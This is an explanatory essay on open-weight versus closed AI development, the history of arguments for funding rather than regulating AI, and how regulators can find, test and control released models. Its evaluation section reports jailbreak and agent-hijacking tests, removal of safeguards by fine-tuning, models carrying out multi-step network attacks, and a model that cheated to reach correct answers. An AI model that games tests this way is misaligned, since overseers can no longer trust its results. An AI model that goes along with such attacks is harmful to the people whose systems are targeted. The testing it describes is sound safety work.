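# Open versus closed development of advanced AI, and whether regulation can keep pace with hardware

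## What open, closed and secret development mean

Open and closed development are two ways of building artificial intelligence (AI), and governments, companies and researchers disagree about which is safer. An open developer publishes some or all of what goes into an AI system so that others can run, study and change it. A closed developer keeps those things private and at most sells access to the finished system. The disagreement is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because a system that can write software or help a scientist may also help someone break into a network or make a weapon.

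The dispute involves three linked questions. Is AI developed openly easier or harder to govern than AI developed privately or in secret? How much do faster and cheaper chips shorten the time in which rules can work? Should governments fund open competition in AI or restrict it?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security, collected statements from both sides in an overview of the debate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks proprietary AI will soon filter most of what people read and see, and considers its near-term dangers considerably greater than those of misused open systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI, another research group, argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly. CSET also complains that people use "open models", "open-source models" and "open weights" interchangeably, so these terms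 need clarifying before the arguments are considered.

### Weights, training, inference and compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. For most purposes, a model is a file of weights, plus a description of how the layers fit together and some code to run it. Anyone who has the file has the ability that the developer paid for, and can copy the file like any other.

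Training sets a model's weights. The model makes a prediction about a piece of data, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, the first and largest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Someone who has the weights can also continue training on new data, called fine-tuning, for far less than the original cost. Outsiders use fine-tuning to adapt a released model to a new job or to remove its safeguards.

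Inference means running a model after it has been trained. Every answer uses some computing power, and models that reason at length before they answer use more. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, which would let other organisations run it on their own chips.

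Compute is the usual short word for computing power. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A task has a total in FLOP and a machine has a speed in FLOP per second, so

total compute = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds.

For example, 50,000 chips each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Laws that place extra duties on developers above a compute threshold use training totals of this kind. Training is a one-time cost, while the cost of inference grows with every user.

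### The dimensions of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six things an AI developer can be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", and a developer can be more or less open on each. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all presented their research at conferences but only sometimes released the code. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratory could go further, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings.

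The kinds of openness are worth separating because they may deserve different verdicts. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques plainly good and was much less sure about code and science, mainly because he feared a race between developers. In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) sorted the same material into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). She also suggested that a developer could publish the part of the code that states what a system is optimising for and withhold the part that does the optimising, so that the public could check the aim without getting the means to achieve it.

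Bostrom's list does not include weights, which matters for anyone applying his arguments today. He was thinking mainly of published code and ideas, which help rival laboratories build systems, whereas published weights help people who have no laboratory. Krakovna came closer to the present problem when she warned against releasing all the code needed to run an artificial general intelligence (a system with the full breadth of human abilities), because anyone with enough computing power could then run it and it would be hard to shut down. CSET judges whether a model is open by whether its weights are available.

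Developers mix these dimensions. In 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models to date but published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, but both have published which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Meta's kind of openness is more useful to researchers who want to examine a model's internals, though officials who want to know how a company handles risk may learn more from OpenAI and Anthropic.

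### A scale from published to hidden

The cases can be ranked by how much an outsider can obtain of the model itself, as opposed to the science or the company's plans.

- Fully open source. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires in its Open Source AI Definition that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Data that the developer cannot legally share needs a full description instead. Apertus, a language model from Swiss public research institutions, stands near this end.
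- Open weights only. Anyone can download, run and modify the model, but nobody outside can rebuild it, because the training data or code stays private. The licence may also forbid some uses, as the one for Meta's Llama 2 did, which is why CSET says that such models should not be called open source. Most of the well-known "open" models belong here.
- Access through a service. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers send in requests, as they do with ChatGPT. The developer can keep records, refuse a request or close an account. Some services are very narrow: Google at first offered its model Gemini 4 Argon mainly to security researchers, according to 凤凰网's *昨天Gemini 4 Argon，今天Fable 5.5，刚宣布超级智能就上猛料* (2026), a Chinese news report.
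- Internal use only. A company uses the model for its own work and offers it to nobody. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad while still unreleased. The public knew of that one because OpenAI chose to announce it.
- Hidden existence. Outsiders do not know that there is a model. This step has no confirmed example to offer, and a project that was good at hiding would not supply one.

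A model can move along the scale. Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The model was therefore closed for twelve days and has been open since. Although a company can withdraw a service, it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded, so the release is permanent.

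Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are private. If the model is offered as a service, they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation.

### Closed and secret

A closed developer is a known organisation that keeps its model weights private. It has an address, a payroll, contracts for chips and electricity, and usually customers. A secret project is AI development whose builders hide its existence or scale from the authorities that would regulate it. Writers on the subject often use the two terms interchangeably. Krakovna's essay contrasts openness with "secrecy", and Bostrom describes companies that publish less than Google or Microsoft as "more secretive or proprietary". CSET divides closed models into those that only the developer can use and those that outsiders can use through an interface, with no separate category for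 models unknown to outsiders.

Confusing closed development with secret development can favour either side of the debate. OpenAI and Google keep their best weights private, but regulators know who they are and can contact them. Evidence that restrictions on open AI would produce more companies like these therefore does not show that restrictions would drive development underground, where no rule can reach it. That argument needs evidence that restrictions would produce hidden projects. On the other side, closed AI may well be easy to regulate when it comes from a handful of firms with known offices, but this does not apply to a project that no authority knows of.

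Secrecy in this sense is relative to a particular regulator. A military programme may be known to its own government but secret from every foreign one, including its treaty partners. Scale also matters, so a well-known closed company would be running a secret project if it trained a much larger model than it had reported to the authorities. A model in internal use is not secret merely because the public has never heard of it, since the regulator may know about it in detail.

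### Open development and open competition

Open development describes a project, while open competition describes an industry in which many developers build advanced AI and publish their models or methods, and nobody needs a licence to take part. Openness and competition can easily exist separately. A single public laboratory that published everything would be developing openly with no competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard but keep their weights private. A government could also license a few developers and require them to publish.

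The two affect each other. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted by CSET, opposes licences for large models because he expects them to impede open-source development, and Bostrom expected shared methods to bring more developers close to the lead. But a government that pays for "open AI" should know whether it is buying published models or more competitors, because the risks and benefits differ.

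### What a regulator has to be able to do

"Governable" is the vaguest word in the dispute. It becomes usable if it means that a regulator can carry out four tasks.

Finding a project means learning that it exists, who runs it and roughly how large it is. Examining it means learning what the model can do and how its developer tests and guards it, which takes access to the model and often to documents and staff. Getting it changed means the developer adds a safeguard, removes an ability or delays a release when the regulator requires it, and the change reaches the copies people are using. Stopping it means ending the model's training or use.

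Openness pushes the four in different directions. Sites such as Hugging Face make it fairly easy to see who has published which model, and anyone can download and examine open weights. However, CSET notes that people can modify and use their copies privately. Internal models are hard to monitor even during development, since, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outsiders know little about how companies build, test and use them.

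While the weights sit on the developer's machines, regulators can control the model through orders to the developer. After a release, the developer may comply fully while thousands of copies keep running unchanged. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The timing mattered because the company could not alter every copy afterward. Whether open AI is "more governable" therefore depends on which regulatory task the speaker means, and people who disagree are sometimes thinking of different tasks.

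### Who leads in late 2026

The strongest closed models in early December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their order depends on the test. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index that combines many benchmarks, with 368 points (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on work in fields such as chip design, biology and law, but thought it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). In late November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Those votes measure what people like, which is not quite the same as ability.

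Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models with 337 points on the index that Raschka used, a level that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which has 323 points and whose weights came out on 1 December. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so well against the frontier. On a different index it trailed only Claude Opus 5.5. Chinese models did less well in Arena's user voting, where the highest-ranked, Kimi K3, came 22nd on the overall list in late November.

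Chinese developers also lead in popularity. Models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek hold most of the top places on Hugging Face, and outsiders have built more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot puts it in the "3T" class, which means roughly three trillion parameters. All of these rankings cover only models the public can use. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

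## The early argument for funding AI instead of regulating it

Three texts published between 2010 and 2015 contain most of the early case for funding AI instead of regulating it. McGinnis (2010), a law professor, argued in *Accelerating AI* that the United States could not enforce a ban on AI research and should pay for safe research instead. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* as developers of OpenCog, an open-source project intended to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). Kaushal and Nolan (2015) condensed a similar case into a few paragraphs for policymakers in Brookings' *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*.

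All of them were thinking about machines that match or exceed people at almost everything and might then escape human control. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had proposed in 2000 that society abandon the technologies that could lead to such machines, a policy he called relinquishment. Relinquishment is far more drastic than licensing or inspection, and some arguments against it do not apply to milder rules.

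### Five premises

Put together from the three texts, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI project needs little besides computers and engineers, so its builders can hide it.
2. Hardware keeps getting cheaper, so every year more people can build advanced AI and hide it.
3. AI has so much military value that some states will refuse to restrict it, or will cheat.
4. Rules slow down the developers who obey them and leave the others alone.
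5. The first project to reach superhuman AI decides the outcome for everyone.

The conclusion is that governments should help good projects succeed instead of trying to restrain bad ones. No single author states the whole argument, and its proponents are more confident in some steps than in others.

McGinnis argues that AI research is easier to conceal than nuclear weapons development. There are only a few ways to build a bomb, and all of them require large facilities that inspectors can look for. There are many possible ways to develop AI, with more likely to be found, and he thought people could do the research in a garage or at an institution no richer than a college. Kaushal and Nolan listed the requirements as "computers, electricity, engineers and caffeine". They guessed, without offering evidence for the number, that dozens of concealed projects probably existed already, and added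 that a developer who moved abroad would still find investors. The premise that AI development is easy to conceal has proved wrong for the most capable models, which take far more chips to train than would fit in a garage, but it holds much better for someone who modifies or runs weights that another developer has published.

For hardware, McGinnis relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He cited a projection that computers would become a million times more powerful in thirty years. Doubling every eighteen months gives twenty doublings in that time, a factor of about 1.05 million. Doubling every two years gives only fifteen, a factor of about 33,000, so the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. McGinnis mostly used the trend to show that human-level AI was plausible. Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics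 and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, had already connected it to regulation, arguing that as technology advances, organisations find it easier to build forbidden systems without a government noticing. Goertzel and Pitt worried similarly that cheap computing power would let developers with little interest in ethics rush ahead by brute force, and they advised building AGI early for that reason. Computation has kept getting cheaper, but leading developers use so much more of it that building a leading model now costs more than it did.

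As evidence of AI's military value, McGinnis cited the Predator drone, of which the United States had ten in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. He thought that Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to talk a determined state out of a powerful weapon, and that an American ban would only give such states more reason to develop AI. He also rejected Joy's suggestion that scientists swear an oath against dangerous AI research. He argued that many would refuse, governments would not let their own scientists keep it, industry would pay people to break it, and nobody can predict which discoveries will matter for AI. His premise that states are unlikely to give up AI has largely held, since no major military power has done so.

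Kaushal and Nolan argued that teams that follow the law spend time and money on compliance, so if evasion is easy, teams that ignore the law gain an advantage. Goertzel and Pitt similarly suggested that regulation might push development underground, where nobody could see the dangers. Compliance does take time and money, but whether evasion gives developers an advantage remains an open question, because nobody has shown that a developer took the lead in AI by evading the law.

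Kaushal and Nolan object so strongly to rules that hold back careful developers because they think a human-level AI might improve itself until it far exceeded people. If the first AI to pass that point ends up dominating, such rules would do much more harm than good. They present this dominance as a possibility, not a certainty. McGinnis makes the weaker claim that friendly AI with a head start in computing power could help people find ways to contain other kinds. The argument about compliance is much weaker without some premise that an early lead matters this much, because a careful developer who finished second would lose little more than some business. Leads have been short so far, but nobody has yet built the self-improving machine that Kaushal and Nolan had in mind, so the premise is untested.

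### Why a treaty might come too late

Someone who doubts that developers can hide might still accept a separate argument about timing. In 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik shocked the United States into a space race. Goertzel and Pitt define an "AGI Sputnik" as an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful, human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. They ask whether governments could ban AGI research before or after such an achievement.

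Goertzel and Pitt think there would be too little time to negotiate a treaty after a breakthrough. Some states might ban the research because of the risks, but others would continue because of the benefits. Arms treaties take years to negotiate, whereas the technology would be advancing at its fastest, and the states that continued would gain an advantage that made the others less willing to stop. Verification would also be harder than for nuclear weapons, because foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from a distance. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that a failed ban might be worse than none, because it would slow AGI somewhat but also move the work from cooperative countries to "rogue nations" that care less about ethics. They think governments might still have time to build a treaty system if the breakthrough turned out to be partly an illusion and severe technical obstacles remained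 before full AGI.

Before a Sputnik moment, governments would have time to regulate AI but no motive, and they would struggle to define what they were banning. Narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, already ran search engines, trading desks and military logistics. Goertzel and Pitt could not imagine the US government forcing everyone back to the search engines of 1997, or catching a hedge-fund programmer who replaced an approved statistical method with a better machine-learning one. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards general intelligence and reached no definite conclusion. If specialists could not distinguish narrow AI from early AGI, legislators were unlikely to do so in a statute.

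The argument is good against a treaty that states begin negotiating only once there is an emergency, but weaker against one they agree on in advance. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the proposals up to that time, describes a plan by the legal scholar Grant Wilson for a treaty with a standing body of experts. Once the experts agreed that a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", member states would have to regulate or even temporarily prohibit it. The slow work of negotiation would then be done before the emergency. States could still cheat, but that is the older objection about concealment, which is unrelated to timing.

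The difficulty of defining AI is also less serious than it looks. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observes that lawyers regularly write precise definitions for imprecise terms, which always cover somewhat too much or too little. He proposes that an agency define AI, revise the definition periodically and submit each version to the legislature. For now, though, Goertzel and Pitt's forecast looks right, since no treaty limits how capable AI systems may become.

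### What the authors wanted to support

"Fund good AI" sounds like a single policy, but the authors had different things in mind.

| Author | What deserves support | Where support would come from | Would the work be open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGinnis | Research on "friendly" AI | Government grants | Not necessarily |
| Kaushal and Nolan | Projects judged beneficial and safe | Government money, staff and technology | Not necessarily |
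| Goertzel and Pitt | Open-source AGI | No government programme proposed | Yes |
| Hibbard | Regulated development | Public research funding alongside regulation | Yes, in his later papers |

McGinnis used "friendly AI" to mean AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. He admitted that the government knew too little to write requirements for such a system, or even to describe the finished product, and thought this might rule out a prize for building one. He therefore modelled his proposal on the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would read applications and choose projects that advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

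Kaushal and Nolan had a more ambitious plan to offer chosen teams money, talent and previously classified technology, with an expected reward far above that of anything else the teams could be doing. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, might help select the teams. Kaushal and Nolan also liked the idea of safety standards vetted by experts, because a responsible team could adopt a proven design and avoid months of argument. They expected such standards to speed up careful developers, whereas they feared regulation would slow them down. But they thought that without unprecedented international cooperation, many countries might turn to a new Manhattan Project. The original, which built the atomic bomb, was a secret government programme with one customer,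 very far from open competition.

Only Goertzel and Pitt argued for openness itself. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and they expected outsiders to find flaws in a public design that its developers had missed. A closed group is also vulnerable to bad actors, since its leaders may come under someone else's influence, a member may defect, or outsiders may take the work by force. Goertzel and Pitt granted that terrorists could copy an open project and make it destructive. But they replied that terrorist groups make little use of the plentiful dangerous knowledge that is already public, apparently because their members can seldom turn published science into working machines. This argument assumes that using the technology takes rare skill, which is more plausible for half-finished research code than for a trained model that anyone with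 enough computing power can run. To their credit, Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and said that nobody could weigh the two sides rigorously.

The early argument gives little support to public funding of open competition. McGinnis and Kaushal and Nolan wanted good projects to finish ahead of bad ones. A project that publishes its methods gives them to the rivals it is supposed to beat, and a competition open to everybody includes teams that no panel has judged safe. Anyone who believes that the first project to succeed will decide the outcome has a reason to keep the favoured project's work private. Someone who wants to fund open competition needs other grounds, such as Goertzel and Pitt's point about outside critics, or a belief that no developer will gain a lasting lead.

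### Hibbard's combination of openness and regulation

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accepted several of the same premises and still wanted regulation. He agreed that AI's benefits would make a ban hard to sustain and that evasion would get easier over time. But he thought the safest course was to develop superhuman machines under regulation, partly because those machines would be good at detecting illegal projects. The rules would govern the values that designers build into a machine, which should serve the long-term well-being of all people, and treaties would extend the rules to other countries. Public research money would offset the delays that regulation causes for law-abiding developers and help them outcompete illegal projects. If funding can do this, a government doesn't have to choose between funding AI and regulating it.

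In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard added openness to the plan. He compared the people who design and pay for advanced AI to elected officials or company directors, because they make decisions on behalf of others and will be tempted to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual remedy for such corruption, he argued, so the public should be able to see the design. He also doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AI would stay friendly as it changed. The next best thing was to let as many intelligent people as possible look for mistakes, and even a supposed proof would need that scrutiny. Hibbard still saw a need for law, asking how anybody could impose safety constraints on AI developers except through the force of government.

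Hibbard argued that if malicious people used the published design, competent and well-meaning people would build better AI first and use it to stop them. Democratic governments had the most resources, and he expected progress to be gradual enough for them to react. This may work against a rival who is trying to take over the world, but it is less convincing against someone who wants to break into a hospital network, because that person can do a great deal of damage without being ahead of anyone. Hibbard has a better reply to those who cite nuclear secrecy as a model. An elite that holds the secrets of the bomb has good reason not to use it, since a nuclear war would destroy the economy it lives on, but it could use sole control of a superhuman AI to become richer and more powerful.

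Hibbard later rejected the idea of the AI garage. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have (Hibbard, 2016). Those resources, and the system's dealings with the outside world, would make a secret project hard to hide, so governments could find and stop it. He now supported openness for a different reason, which was that it would let people check what an AI system is really for. His example was Volkswagen, whose emissions software did not do what the company said it did, while trade secrecy kept outsiders from reading the code.

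### Replies from supporters of regulation

Sotala and Yampolskiy saw serious obstacles to regulation. They thought that it would have to be global, that a single uncooperative state might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that developers who privately considered the rules silly would obey them only on paper. They were more sceptical of several authors' claim that AGI is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, because leading research in advanced technology tends to take large investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect.

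Sotala and Yampolskiy ended up "generally supportive of regulation", though unsure which kind would work. Governments have brought many technologies under international rules, and the two thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. Their disagreement with McGinnis is more about strategy than fact. He expects states to compete whatever anyone does and asks how the right side can win, while they think the competition itself is a large part of the danger. They also cite the economist James Miller's warning that corporations can race as well as states, and that each additional developer gives the others more reason to take risks. If Miller is right, funding more competitors could make things worse.

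Scherer, a lawyer, conceded even more about concealment than Sotala and Yampolskiy did. He thought McGinnis had overstated the resources that AI research takes, since anyone with a laptop could contribute to an open-source project. On one day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and those whose profiles gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India. A regulator would struggle to identify who was responsible for such a product. Scherer still considered effective regulation possible, because large corporations already did much of the development and their share was growing.

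Scherer proposed a new agency that would test AI systems and certify the safe ones, but could not ban the rest. If a certified system harmed someone, the victim would have to prove that a company had been negligent. If an uncertified system did, everyone who had developed, distributed, sold or operated it would be liable without proof of fault, and the victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. A company that wants customers would therefore have good reason to seek certification. But the threat of a lawsuit would do much less to deter a secret project that sells nothing, and compensation is no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay or collect it. Scherer accepted that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, rules as strict as those for approving new medicines might be necessary. He also thought regulation was compatible with McGinnis's subsidies, since a government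 could pay for safety research and then penalise developers who ignored the results.

### Can a government that cannot recognise danger choose what to fund?

McGinnis returned to the subject in *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), which opposes regulation partly because regulators "could not tell" which lines of research threaten humanity's existence. It then recommends subsidies for AI that does not pose such a threat. But officials would have to make the same distinction to decide what to subsidize, so on its face the objection applies equally to both policies.

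McGinnis relies on peer review, in which scientists would choose the projects to fund so that officials wouldn't have to. But a licensing board could hire the same kinds of experts as a grant panel. Specialists would staff Scherer's agency, and they would see an applicant's full source code and test results before deciding.

A grant panel's job still differs from a regulator's. The panel only has to compare the projects that apply, whereas a regulator has to judge every project, including those whose owners would rather avoid regulation. Applicants volunteer information because they want money. A bad grant wastes some of the budget, while a bad ban may end valuable research. The funded work should also teach everyone more about the dangers, the benefit McGinnis stressed in 2022.

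The point about mistakes fits badly with the rest of the argument, though. If the first project to succeed decides everything, a grant to a team that only looks safe could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. McGinnis's advice to start small would limit the damage, but a small programme is unlikely to give friendly AI the head start he wants. Sotala and Yampolskiy found the same problem in the general strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, because people often do not know which are which. Better communication networks, for example, might give a hostile AI more machines to break into, or they might be more resistant to attack.

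The claim that AI is cheap to build is also in tension with the proposal to spend public money on it. If a few engineers with ordinary computers can build the decisive system, extra funding gives the good team only a small advantage. If funding gives a large advantage, the leading projects will be expensive, and a regulator can find them through their contracts, buildings and power bills. The argument avoids this problem only if some projects are both well financed and well hidden, which might be true of a foreign military programme but not of a team in a garage. McGinnis's reasoning is therefore much more persuasive about treaties between rival states than about a government's rules for companies on its own territory.

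## What regulators can do about an openly released model

A government that wants to control an open model has to deal with both the company that publishes the weights and everyone who later holds a copy. It has much more power over the company, but most of that power ends when the model is released.

### Finding the model

A regulator rarely has to search for an open model, because developers advertise their releases. CSET points out that a few well-funded companies make many of the popular base models that others adapt, so officials could concentrate on those companies. The adapted versions are harder to track. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio also let people run compressed models on home computers, where no cloud company can observe them.

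An open-weight model is easy to find once it is released, but its developer may train it as privately as any other company would, and a government may learn of it on the same day as everyone else. Some developers give a little notice. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, which gave officials eleven days' notice.

### Examining it

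CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what an outsider can learn from open weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests AI models for the US government. Z.ai is a Beijing company, and its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The testers did not need Z.ai's permission. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on their own cloud servers, and checked the set-up by reproducing the company's published scores on two tests. They then compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models, with these results in per cent:

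| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad-level science questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
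| PUMaC 2024 | Solve contest mathematics for secondary schools | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models in mathematics but was far behind in hacking and software. To get a single ranking, CAISI used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

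A model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The best fit put GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private so that no developer could train on the answers.

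CAISI also tested the model's safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used public jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks in which it worked step by step towards a functioning attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 public methods for hijacking an AI agent, such as hiding instructions in an email, worked against it.

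Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it, so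 the result applies best to small, badly protected networks. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only a selection of tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

Private organisations can do the same work. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran its own copies of both models for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found the next version of Z.ai's model had cheated to reach some correct answers. In principle anyone can do this testing, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A university department could easily find that much memory too expensive.

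Examiners can't learn everything from open weights, which contain no direct record of the training data or of what the developer knew about the risks. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model. Officials may not publish everything they find. In August 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna complained in a letter that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results (Khanna (2026)).

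Timing is a bigger problem, because officials can examine an open model most thoroughly when it is too late to change it. CAISI (2026) finished evaluating GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the weights. The Kimi K3 results came out in time to influence the release, but Moonshot published the weights as planned. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can issue guidelines for testing AI but cannot make them binding, as an article in Just Security explains.

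### Changing it and stopping it

If a regulator orders a change after release, the developer can publish a corrected version, but copies of the old one will keep working, and the regulator can't alter or withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights, since it gives people a dependable model that no supplier can alter or withdraw.

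Closed developers protect their models by training them to refuse harmful requests, screening questions and answers with separate programs, watching for suspicious behaviour and banning users. After an open release, only the training is sure to remain with the weights, and people who have the weights can remove its effects. Özcan and colleagues add that users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weaken its safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. Gomes rightly objects that closed models share some of this weakness, because many companies let customers fine-tune them through a service. But those companies can still inspect the result and end the customer's access.

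A government cannot stop an open model completely, because it would have to find and erase every copy, including those on disconnected drives and in other countries. It can only make the model harder to get and less useful to people who obey the law.

### Who is still within reach

The developer is the most useful target if the regulator acts before release. The regulator can require tests, ask the developer to train out dangerous abilities, or delay publication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release, so it encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to businesses that will use the model. This approach is limited when the developer is abroad, since an American or British regulator has little direct authority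 over what Z.ai or Moonshot publishes in Beijing. The Chinese government has that authority, but in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that its rules for generative AI dealt mainly with matters such as content, intellectual property and users' rights.

Hosting sites are the next point of control. Hugging Face can delete a model and its known variants, which would stop most casual users from finding them. But anyone who already has a copy can upload it elsewhere under another name.

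Few people own the hardware that a model with trillions of parameters needs, so regulators can act through the cloud companies that rent it out. Governments can tell these companies to stop offering a particular model and to find out who is renting large numbers of chips. This works best for the largest models and does little about small or compressed ones that run on a customer's own machines.

Businesses that deploy a model have customers, assets and a reputation to protect. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, as Gomes describes them, they can be liable for the harm caused by a modified model they deploy. The AI Act is less help here. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes far too little compute to reach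 any such threshold.

A developer can also write restrictions into its licence, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, according to the newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Gomes would prefer to build controls into chips to record or limit what they run, though he accepts that chips already in use are a problem for this plan.

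Together these measures could reach most commercial use of an open model. They are weakest against a criminal group or hostile state that already has the weights and runs them privately, which is the kind of user that worries governments most.

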